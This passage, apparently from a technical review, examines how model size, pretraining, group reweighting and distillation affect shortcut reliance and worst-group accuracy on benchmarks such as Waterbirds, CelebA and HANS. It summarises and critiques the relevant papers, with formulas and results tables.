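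Small networks can also have enough capacity to avoid a shortcut. Group DRO corrected most of the shortcut failure in Lee and Lee's ResNet-18 without adding any parameters, so a lack of capacity does not explain why a network that large uses the background. Below some size, a network must lack the capacity, and BERT-tiny, which still followed the overlap rule after six passes through MNLI, may be that small.

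### Larger models that did worse

The strongest evidence against the capacity argument comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Enlarging models past the point where they fitted every training example lowered average error but raised error on the worst group.

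The CelebA models were ResNet-10s with widths from 1 to 96, and the shortcut was to infer hair colour from gender. For Waterbirds, each image went through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, and a simple classifier was trained on m random combinations of the output features, with m ranging from 1 to 10,000.

These models used a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set:

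loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ / p_g(i)

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and p_g(i) is the share of training examples that belong to example i's group. Each group then contributes equally to the loss, so on Waterbirds one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The table compares this with plain training, which Sagawa and colleagues report in an appendix.

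| Worst-group test error (%) | Best small model | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Waterbirds, plain | about 44 | about 44 |
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6 | over 60 |
| CelebA, plain | over 50 | over 50 |

The best small model on Waterbirds had 90 random features, and the best on CelebA had a width of 1. Neither could fit all its training data. Their worst-group errors on the training set were 17.7 per cent for Waterbirds and 12.4 per cent for CelebA.

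This inability helps small models under the reweighted loss. A classifier that follows the background gets two of the four groups wrong, and those groups now carry half the weight. A small model cannot correct these errors by memorising the images, so it gets a lower loss by using features of the bird. A large model can follow the background and memorise the 240 conflicting images, perhaps from incidental details. It then has zero training error, but what it memorised does not help it classify new images of waterbirds on land.

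A large model could instead use the bird's features and memorise the images it would misclassify using them. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires less memorising. In their simulated data, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90 per cent of 3,000 examples. The genuine feature is noisy, and the best rule based on it is right about 84 per cent of the time. A model that uses the spurious feature therefore has about 300 exceptions to memorise, compared with about 480 if it uses the genuine one. If the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time, using it would leave 1,500 exceptions. In their simulations with that balance, the large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones.

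They prove the point for a linear model that has extra noise inputs it can use for memorising. Out of all the solutions that fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest weights. For a model that uses only the spurious feature, a solution exists with

‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_conf / σ²

and every solution that uses only the genuine feature has

‖w‖² ≥ c · n / σ²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, n_conf is the number of conflicting examples, σ² is the strength of the noise inputs, and a, b and c are constants. The ‖w‖² needed to use the shortcut grows with the number of conflicting examples, while the ‖w‖² needed to use the genuine feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. When at most one example in 2,001 conflicts and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the genuine one, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With unlimited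 data, the smallest model, which has no noise inputs, has a worst-group error below a quarter.

In the simulations, the model relies on the shortcut because it is less noisy than the genuine feature. This mechanism differs from simplicity bias, since the two features are equally easy to learn. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that models may rely on real shortcuts for other reasons, such as the complexity of the genuine rule.

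Changing the data reversed the effect of size. When Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded images until all four groups were the size of the smallest, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA this left 3.4 per cent of the training data, but a large model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best reweighted small model. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent.

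The Waterbirds experiment is weaker evidence about small networks than it appears, because every model in it uses the same ResNet-18 to process the images and only the classifier on top varies in size. The CelebA experiment is closer to a comparison of small and large networks, because it varies the width of the whole ResNet-10.

### Size under plain training

Reweighting by group requires a label for the shortcut feature on every training image, which engineers seldom have. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore tested the effect of model size under ordinary training, without reweighting. They varied the depth or width of ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and BERT models, and compared pretrained networks with randomly initialised ones. Their tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the CelebA hair-colour task and a second CelebA task, recognising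 lipstick, in which earrings are the shortcut.

Larger models did at least as well on the worst group in all of these settings. Larger pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks, or on any task when models were trained from scratch.

Pham and colleagues report that a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18.39 per cent less worst-group error on Waterbirds than a pretrained ResNet-18. They do not say whether this is in percentage points or a proportion of the smaller model's error. The only accuracy they tabulate for plain training on Waterbirds is 39.5 per cent on the worst group, an error of about 60 per cent. If the ResNet-18 had a similar error and the 18.39 per cent is a proportion, the improvement would be about 11 percentage points.

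Either way, size mattered less than group labels. Pham and colleagues set their plain-training results beside the group DRO results from the 2019 paper:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Plain training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.4 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 77.7 |

The two columns come from different experiments with different settings, so the gaps between them are approximate. But the Waterbirds gap is 45 points, far more than Pham and colleagues gained by using a much larger network.

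The two papers' results are consistent once we account for the training objective. Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with plain training, and worst-group error fell as they added features, then levelled off near 50 per cent. In Sagawa and colleagues' own plain-training runs, worst-group error was about 44 per cent at every size. With reweighting, their large models reached 42.4 per cent at best, nearly the same as without it. Their theory predicts this, because a linear classifier that can fit all its training data ends up at the same solution with or without the weights. Enlarging a reweighted model therefore raises its error to about that of a model with plain training. The 2020 result is no reason to expect a small network to do better than a large one when both get plain training.

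Bombari and Mondelli offer a theoretical reason for the flat results. Their measure of reliance keeps the background of an image, replaces the object with an unrelated one, and computes the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In their analysis, a very wide network with random hidden weights, of which only the output layer learns, behaves like linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The strength of that penalty is

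λ′ = 2μ̃²d / (μ₁²n) + 2dλ / (μ₁²p)

where the object and the background each have d inputs, n is the number of examples, p is the number of trainable parameters, λ is any penalty the engineer adds, and μ₁ and μ̃ depend on the network's activation function. If λ is zero, the second term disappears and p no longer matters. The remaining penalty is still positive, so the model keeps some reliance on the background, but extra parameters neither increase nor reduce it. The proof requires p to be much larger than n and does not cover networks that learn their own features, so it cannot explain the improvement in pretrained models.

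LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. (They describe the 2020 finding as one about plain training, although it depends on the reweighted loss.) Which method works depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the two classes were the same size lowered worst-group accuracy. This would cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, discarding data worked well, but showing the rarer class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse over a long training run, probably because the network overfitted to the few blond men.

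Class balance may explain part of the pattern in Pham and colleagues' results. MultiNLI's classes are balanced from the start, and larger pretrained models did better on it. The CelebA hair-colour task has nearly six non-blond faces for every blond one, and size made no difference. Waterbirds fits this explanation less well, because larger models did better on it even though it has more than three landbirds for every waterbird.

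### Learning from exceptions or memorising them

A pretrained model may already have features that explain why conflicting examples are exceptions, so it may not need to memorise each one as the large models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments did. Tu and colleagues tested whether this is why pretrained language models do better on HANS.

They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues found only 261, perhaps because the two groups matched words differently.) They then ranked all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them from the training data, starting with the highest. Every model did worse on HANS as they removed more. After they removed 6.4 per cent of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining.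 Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower the scores.

RoBERTa-large, the largest model and one of those with the most pretraining text, held up slightly better than the others. But pretraining on general text was not enough to teach the models that word overlap is a poor guide to entailment, and they also needed counterexamples in the task data. Since 25,000 is far more than 727, the removed pairs also included many with high but incomplete overlap, which may also have helped the models.

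The course of training also suggests that BERT learned from the exceptions. Its training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80 per cent overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero, longer than its average loss did. BERT seems to have done more than memorise these pairs, because its accuracy on similar pairs in the development set, which it had not trained on, kept rising until about the tenth pass, while overall accuracy stopped rising around the fifth.

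Tu and colleagues' HANS scores also help separate size from pretraining, since BERT and RoBERTa differ mainly in how much text they learned from.

| HANS accuracy (%) | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 49.9 | – |
| BERT, 16 GB of text | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, about 160 GB | 74.1 | 77.1 |

Pretraining raises the base model's score by 12.6 points without changing its size. Pretraining on ten times as much text adds another 11.6 points, more than the 8.9 gained by moving from BERT-base to BERT-large. With the extra text, the larger model's advantage shrinks to 3 points, which may be partly noise. RoBERTa-base scores higher than BERT-large. On PAWS, however, neither size nor extra text helps much.

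### How much data a better rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine complexity, data and pretraining in one calculation. They treat learning as finding the shortest complete description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the information needed to correct its predictions:

total cost = L + N · c

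L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained. A shortcut has a low L and a higher c. A better rule takes over when N exceeds

N* = (L_better − L_shortcut) / (c_shortcut − c_better)

Suppose a rule based on the background is right for 95 per cent of images, leaving about 0.29 bits per image unexplained, and a rule based on the bird is always right. If the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 3,500 images. If the background rule is right for 99 per cent of images, it takes about 12,400. Removing all the conflicting examples, as Tu and colleagues came close to doing, would leave the background rule with no errors, so no amount of data would favour the bird rule.

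Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to encode the better rule, because the network already has some of the structure that rule requires. If pretraining halved the extra 1,000 bits in this example, the switch would come at about 1,750 images. Their suggestion fits the HANS results, where pretrained models learned from a few exceptions and unpretrained ones did not.

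Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that a network had to classify as below or above 5. Each digit had a colour that partly predicted the answer. Some experiments also used a watermark, which predicted the answer well in the training environments but required learning many separate patterns. The researchers varied how reliable and complex these features were, and calculated the amount of data at which the network should switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

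Training on more data can lead networks to rely on a complicated shortcut. In the watermark experiments, networks relied most on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, then shifted to the watermark when they had enough examples to learn its patterns.

The network's size does not appear in the formula, but it could affect L. Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly a network learns a feature, by adding up its excess loss before it converges. If a large network learned to recognise birds from fewer images, it would have a lower L for the bird rule and would stop relying on the background sooner. But it might also learn the background faster. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features. Real networks often blend features, and their reliance on a shortcut declines gradually around the predicted switch point.

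### What each comparison isolates

Only some of these experiments change one factor at a time.

| Comparison | What changes | Effect on shortcut failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, wider networks | Size | No change |
| Sagawa and colleagues, reweighted loss | Size | Larger models do worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, balanced subset | Size | Larger models do better |
| Pham and colleagues, no pretraining | Size | Little change |
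| Pham and colleagues, pretrained models | Size, in pretraining and fine-tuning | Larger models do better on two of four tasks |
| Tu and colleagues, BERT-base with and without pretraining | Pretraining | Pretrained model does better on HANS |
| Tu and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa | Pretraining text | More text helps on HANS |
| Tu and colleagues, counterexamples removed | Task data | Most of the benefit of pretraining disappears |

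The flat results without pretraining are weaker evidence than they look, since a network trained from random weights on only 4,795 Waterbirds images may never learn to recognise the birds well at any size. It would then fail partly because it recognises the birds poorly, which extra parameters might not fix.

The comparison of pretrained models is the closest to the choice an engineer faces, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of what a larger network can learn from the same pretraining data. Pham and colleagues also used the same training settings for every size within a series, which keeps the comparison consistent but may favour some sizes over others. Settings alone can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 50 points.

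A general model usually differs from a small task model in size, pretraining and task data, so CLIP's better score on Waterbirds is not evidence that a ResNet-18 fails because it is small. Size probably contributes when pretraining gives the larger network better features, but a small network can make up much of the difference with better pretraining, as RoBERTa-base does against BERT-large, or with more examples that conflict with the shortcut.

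## Distilling from a teacher that uses the shortcut

Researchers often write that distillation "amplifies" a shortcut, but they mean two different things. Some mean that the student relies on the shortcut more than its teacher does. This comparison matters to an engineer replacing a large model with a small one, but the same small network might have relied on the shortcut just as much after learning from labels alone. Others mean that the distilled student relies on the shortcut more than the direct student, which has the same size and design but no teacher. Only this second comparison measures the effect of distillation itself.

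Comparing a distilled student with its teacher can give the opposite answer to comparing it with a student trained directly. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, write that distillation increases reliance on spurious correlations, since the student may have less capacity than the teacher. On Waterbirds, they report a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent for the teacher, 33.8 for the direct student, and 67.9 or 84.9 for the distilled student, depending on the weight given to the teacher's soft labels. The distilled student is worse than its teacher but far better than the direct student. That teacher had special training against the shortcut, whereas most teachers have had only plain training and use the shortcut themselves.

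### How soft labels carry a shortcut or soften it

At temperature 1, the distillation loss pulls the student's probability for each class i towards a mixture of the label and the teacher's output:

targetᵢ = (1 − α) · yᵢ + α · pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, pᵢ is the teacher's probability, and α is the weight on the teacher. For example, a teacher following the overlap rule might give "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for the premise "The actor paid the judge" and the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor". With α at 0.5, the student's target for "entailment" is 0.45, so the correct answer still has a slightly higher target. With α at 0.9, the target for "entailment" is 0.81 and the student learns the wrong answer. The wrong answer has the higher target once α exceeds about 0.56.

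A teacher seldom makes such mistakes on its own training data. A large network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, and its soft labels for them then nearly match the true labels. The shortcut can still affect the teacher's confidence. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 logits on an aligned image and by 5 on a conflicting image that the teacher has memorised. At temperature 1, the teacher gives the correct class a probability above 0.99 in both cases. At temperature 4, it gives 0.92 and 0.78, so the student is trained to be less confident on the conflicting image. New, unlabelled transfer examples would expose the shortcut more directly, because the teacher has not memorised their answers.

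Soft labels can also weaken a shortcut. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the student becomes more certain, so a student that uses word overlap benefits from giving it more and more weight. If the teacher's probability for "entailment" is only 0.8, the student's loss is lowest at 0.8 and rises if the student becomes more certain. The student may still use overlap, but other evidence can outweigh it more easily. *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) argues more generally that softer outputs can prevent a student from becoming overconfident on noisy examples. Soft labels help against a shortcut only if the teacher is unsure about examples where the shortcut is the main evidence. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that temperature scaling and similar remedies don't change the student's objective, which is to imitate the teacher.

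A teacher that uses the shortcut may still help if it uses the shortcut less than a student trained without a teacher would. Teachers often do use it less, because they are usually larger than the student.

### Compressed BERT models

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, compared BERT-base with smaller models on three tasks. They used HANS as the challenge set for MNLI. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they used two "symmetric" test sets designed so that clues in the claim alone would not help. For QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, they used two versions of PAWS. They fine-tuned every model for five passes through the data at the same learning rate and averaged three runs.

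Four of the smaller models have six layers and 66 million parameters. Two of them, DistilBERT and MiniLM, were distilled from BERT during pretraining. The other two had no teacher. One consists of BERT's first six layers, and the other was pretrained from scratch.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | QQP | PAWS, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
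| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 |
| Six layers, pretrained without a teacher | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 |

All four small models lose at most 3.4 points on MNLI but about 8 on HANS. The six-layer model pretrained without a teacher does better than the distilled models on MNLI's and FEVER's challenge sets. Du and colleagues conclude that compression, not just small size, makes the distilled models less robust.

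The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The four HANS scores are within 1 point of each other and close to the 50 per cent floor, where one sentence template can account for the difference. The lead on the symmetric set is 1.3 to 2.8 points, or 9 to 20 of its 712 examples. On PAWS, the order changes and DistilBERT scores highest of the four.

Nor do these scores test whether a teacher passes on the overlap rule, because DistilBERT and MiniLM had a teacher only during pretraining.

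### Pruning and the relative-bias ratio

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing parts of it. Du and colleagues removed the weights closest to zero while fine-tuning BERT-base on each task, until they reached a chosen level of sparsity. To compare models, they divide each model's spurious gap by its ordinary accuracy, then divide the result by the same figure for BERT-base:

relative bias = [(D − C) / D] for the compressed model ÷ [(D − C) / D] for BERT-base

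D is accuracy on the ordinary development set and C is accuracy on the challenge set. For the model with 40 per cent of its weights removed, the calculation on MNLI and HANS is

[(84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0] ÷ [(84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2] = 0.3488 ÷ 0.2898 = 1.204

A ratio above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base does.

| Weights removed | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Relative bias |
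|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 1.182 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.204 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 1.266 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 1.249 |

Du and colleagues report a ratio of 1.289 for DistilBERT, but the accuracies in their table give 1.304. Rounding explains only part of the difference, because the unrounded accuracies would still give at least about 1.296. Their ratios for MiniLM and for the six-layer model pretrained without a teacher are also slightly lower than those calculated from the table. The four models rank in the same order with either set of ratios.

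A more serious problem with the ratio is that a model near the HANS floor can lower it by getting worse at MNLI. In the last two rows of the table, the model with 70 per cent of its weights removed does worse on both tests than the one with 60 per cent removed, yet its relative bias is lower. Bhargava and colleagues' scores from the Hugging Face program would give BERT-tiny a relative bias of 0.63, suggesting that it relies on shortcuts much less than BERT-base does, although it follows the overlap rule almost without exception. The same effect makes the distilled six-layer models look worse than the truncated BERT. MiniLM's ratio is higher than the truncated model's mainly because MiniLM is 2.3 points better on MNLI.

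Removing a fifth of BERT-base's weights did not lower its raw accuracy on MNLI but lowered it by 4.3 points on HANS, so an engineer who checked only MNLI would have missed the loss. Removing 28 of its 144 attention heads, the units that determine which words affect one another, had a similar effect, and three versions pruned this way scored 84.0 to 84.2 per cent on MNLI but 53.7 to 55.5 on HANS. The exact size of these losses is uncertain, because they are all measured against the same BERT-base score of 59.8 on HANS. If accuracy varies between seeds as much as Tu and colleagues found for BERT-base, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of nearly 3 points.

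Du and colleagues also measured accuracy on the easy and hard subsets of MNLI that Gururangan and colleagues defined. The gap was 16.1 points with 40 per cent of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85 per cent removed. Du and colleagues interpret the wider gap as overfitting to shortcuts, but heavily pruned models could equally be losing the ability to handle hard examples first. The paper reports that training became unstable above 70 per cent sparsity, so this loss of ability probably explains much of the increase at 85 per cent.

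### Adding a teacher trained on the task

A later experiment in the same paper is a better test of a flawed teacher. Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each task in the ordinary way, so it learned the task's shortcuts, and then used its soft labels to train MiniLM and the 40 per cent pruned model. The soft labels had a weight of 0.9 in the loss. The direct students in the table started from the same point but learned only from the dataset's labels.

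| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | PAWS, Wikipedia and QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4, 60.7 | 46.8, 31.0 |
| MiniLM, with teacher | 83.1 | 53.7 | 56.5, 61.0 | 46.7, 31.8 |
| Pruned BERT, labels only | 84.0 | 54.7 | 57.2, 64.0 | 46.6, 32.4 |
| Pruned BERT, with teacher | 84.1 | 56.2 | 58.4, 64.5 | 47.3, 33.2 |
| BERT-base (the teacher) | 84.2 | 59.8 | 58.9, 64.5 | 48.9, 34.7 |

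Distilling from the teacher raised the student's score in nine of the ten comparisons on challenge sets. On HANS, it closed 27 per cent of the gap between MiniLM and BERT-base and 29 per cent of the gap for the pruned model. Distillation therefore did not make the students rely on the shortcut more than direct training did, although both distilled students still scored lower on HANS than their teacher.

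Most of the improvements are small, and Du and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across the three runs. They also give only total HANS scores, so MiniLM's extra 2.3 points could come from telling entailment from non-entailment better, or partly from answering "non-entailment" more often.

### Smoothing the teacher on easy examples

Du and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the teacher's own lack of robustness. Their remedy, Robust Model Compression, lowers the teacher's confidence on examples that a shortcut probably solves. It does not require identifying the shortcut.

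They first prune BERT-base to five levels of sparsity, from 20 to 85 per cent, and record each training example's loss at every level. If the loss hardly changes, the example counts as easy. If it varies widely, the example counts as hard. Sorting development examples this way agreed with the earlier easy/hard division 82.8 per cent of the time. The variance v of the five losses then gives each example a difficulty score:

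d = d_min + (1 − d_min) · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

The most variable example gets a score d of 1, and the least variable gets d_min, which is 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP. The method then raises each of the teacher's probabilities for an example to the power d and rescales them to add up to 1.

This is the same as giving each example its own temperature, 1/d. The hardest MNLI example keeps the teacher's original probabilities, and the easiest gets a temperature of 2. If the teacher's probabilities for an easy pair are 0.87 for entailment, 0.12 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, smoothing changes them to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entailment is still the most probable label, but the student is trained to predict it with less confidence.

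| Accuracy (%) | MiniLM, MNLI | MiniLM, HANS | Pruned BERT, MNLI | Pruned BERT, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1 | 53.7 | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| Equal smoothing of all examples | 82.7 | 53.8 | 84.2 | 56.5 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 82.8 | 55.7 | 83.8 | 56.3 |
| Robust Model Compression | 83.7 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 58.6 |

The method brings MiniLM to within 2 points of its teacher on HANS without lowering its MNLI score. MiniLM's accuracy gap between easy and hard examples narrows from 17.7 to 15.7 points, mostly because accuracy on hard examples rises from 73.2 to 74.9 per cent. On FEVER's symmetric sets, the pruned student scores 61.9 and 66.4 per cent, better than BERT-base on both, so a student can become more robust than its teacher. The method makes little difference on PAWS.

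Equal smoothing barely improves on ordinary distillation, which suggests that the new method's gain comes from choosing which examples to smooth. The gain could also come from stronger smoothing, because the new method uses a power as low as 0.5 on the easiest examples, while equal smoothing used 0.9 throughout. Using 0.5 for every example would show which explanation is right. *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, also beat ordinary distillation for MiniLM. Reweighting examples can therefore help more than adding a flawed teacher.

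### A planted shortcut in network traffic

In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers over One Year*, Abbasi (2026) planted an artificial shortcut and compared how much a teacher and its students relied on it. The classifiers use the size, timing and direction of data packets, rather than text or images, to identify which of 102 web services produced an encrypted internet connection. Abbasi fixed the hypotheses and analysis before computing the main results, and registered them publicly.

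The planted feature had eight values, each corresponding to 12 or 13 of the services, so the feature alone could not identify a service. During training, it matched the true service with a set probability, called its reliability, and was random otherwise. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the student had 101,000. Distillation used a temperature of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the soft labels.

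Abbasi used a flip test to measure reliance on the feature, defined as macro-F1 when the feature matches the true service minus macro-F1 when it has a wrong value. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false identifications and counts every service equally.

| Reliability in training | Teacher | Direct student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
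| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

At 90 per cent reliability, the distilled student relied on the feature nearly twice as much as its teacher, which is amplification in the first sense. But the direct student relied on it almost as much as the distilled student, so distillation added at most 0.011. At 100 per cent, distillation lowered reliance by 0.075, about half the gap between the direct student and the teacher. Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance at these two levels, but it lowered reliance by 0.032 on average.

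The teacher's smaller reliance on the shortcut at 50 and 90 per cent did not pass to the student. In Du and colleagues' experiments, however, a more robust teacher made students more robust, though less so than the teacher itself. The tasks and measures are too different to tell why the results disagree, but a teacher that uses the shortcut less does not guarantee an improvement in the student.

Abbasi attributes both students' higher reliance on the shortcut to their size. This is plausible, but the teacher also had a different design and trained for 10 passes through the data, while the students trained for 20. The shortcut experiment used one size of student, three random seeds and a single week of traffic. That week came from the validation data, which Abbasi had already used to make design decisions, so the experiment was less independent of those decisions than the tests on later weeks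 were.

In another condition, the teacher trained with the planted feature at 90 or 100 per cent reliability, and the student received the teacher's soft labels but inputs without the feature. The student could not learn the shortcut, so any effect had to come through the soft labels. For comparison, Abbasi trained students from teachers that had trained with a random planted feature.

The shortcut-using teachers produced more overconfident students. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose by 0.86 percentage points. The planted feature probably helped the teachers classify traffic that was ambiguous from the packets alone. Their soft labels would then have been more certain than the packets justified, and the students would have copied that certainty without having the evidence for it. The students' macro-F1 did not change, and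 they became slightly better at recognising traffic from unfamiliar services, although Abbasi had predicted that they would get worse.

An analysis that Abbasi added after seeing the main results supports the idea that soft labels carry more than a teacher's answers. It used two teachers that differed only in their random seed. When the students ranked connections by how unfamiliar they looked, each student's ranking was closer to its own teacher's than to the other teacher's. A student trained only on the top answers of the study's main teacher did not show this closer match to its own teacher.

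### Exaggerated teacher errors

A student may also copy its teacher's systematic mistakes when they don't come from shortcuts. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) studied which classes gain and which lose from distillation by comparing distilled ResNets on ImageNet with ResNets of the same depth trained without distillation.

| Layers in student | Layers in teacher | Change on the ten worst classes (points) | Change in average accuracy (points) |
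|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 | 34 | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 | 50 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 | 34 | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 | 50 | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.43 | +0.39 |

Distillation reduced performance on the worst classes in every case, even when it improved the average. This also happens when the student and teacher have the same depth, so it does not depend on the student being smaller.

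The result does not hold for every dataset. On the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, distillation improved accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. When Lukasik and colleagues made some CIFAR-100 classes very rare, distillation still raised average accuracy, from 43.2 to 45.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3 to 0.9 per cent. Distillation did no harm when they made the same change to CIFAR-10, so rare classes alone do not cause the problem.

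To find the cause, they sorted the classes of the altered CIFAR-100 into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student's accuracy on these sets was generally even lower than the teacher's. Here the distilled student does worse than its teacher, whereas in the ImageNet table it does worse than the direct student.

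These groups are classes, so the results are not direct evidence about shortcuts. Lukasik and colleagues came closer when they used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. Distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. They still did not test which features the models used.

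Their remedy gives each class its own weight α on the teacher. They estimate α from the teacher's performance on held-out data, because a large teacher may get all its training examples right. If the teacher does badly enough on a class, they set α to zero, and the student learns that class from labels alone. On the altered CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2 per cent, better than ordinary distillation or the direct student. Applying the remedy to Waterbirds would require a weight for each combination of bird and background. A single weight for all waterbirds would mix those on water, which the teacher classifies correctly, with those on land, which it often misclassifies.

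*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in more than 20 image and language settings, where students exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels. In the image settings, when the teacher had low confidence, the student often had even less. In most language settings, the student tended to be more confident than the teacher when the teacher's confidence was already high. The pattern also appeared when teacher and student had the same design, but it was absent from some language settings where their designs differed.

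They offer an explanation that may apply to shortcuts. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. In linear regression, after training time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of what it will eventually learn along a direction with variation λ. A student learns from a teacher that has itself stopped at some time T, so its fraction is

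(1 − exp(−λt)) · (1 − exp(−λT))

Suppose one direction has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.1, and the teacher stops at T = 3. When a model trained on labels has learned 90 per cent along the strong direction, it has learned 21 per cent along the weak one. When the student reaches 90 per cent along the strong direction, it has learned only 7 per cent along the weak one.

If a shortcut lies along a strong direction, as Bombari and Mondelli argue for image backgrounds, distillation could make a student rely on it even more. This is an inference, since Nagarajan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks. They also show that relying more on strong directions can improve accuracy, which makes sense when those directions carry useful information and the weak ones carry mostly noise.

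*What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) tested more carefully whether students copy their teachers' errors, comparing accuracy class by class on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. At a temperature of 2, the distilled student's accuracy differed significantly from that of a student trained without distillation on 77 of the 1,000 classes, and from the teacher's on 314. At a temperature of 6, it differed from the undistilled student's on 212 classes and from the teacher's on 193. The student's strengths and weaknesses were therefore more like the teacher's at the higher temperature, although average accuracy differed by less than 1 point between the two temperatures.

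Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They measured how often a student gives the teacher's answer, separately for examples the teacher gets right and wrong. They compared this with two controls trained without that teacher, one from labels alone and one with the teacher's soft labels replaced by equal probabilities for every class, which softens the labels without adding information.

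Where students did become noticeably more like their teachers, agreement usually rose most on the teachers' wrong answers. The effect depended on how closely the teacher fitted its training data, because a teacher that reproduces its training labels almost perfectly has few errors to pass on through the same data. On a reduced version of ImageNet, one set of teachers got 99.98 per cent of the training images right, and distillation raised agreement on their errors by only about 0.2 percentage points. Other teachers, trained on randomly altered images, got 84 per cent of the training images right, although they did better on the test set. Distillation raised agreement on their errors by about 12 points.

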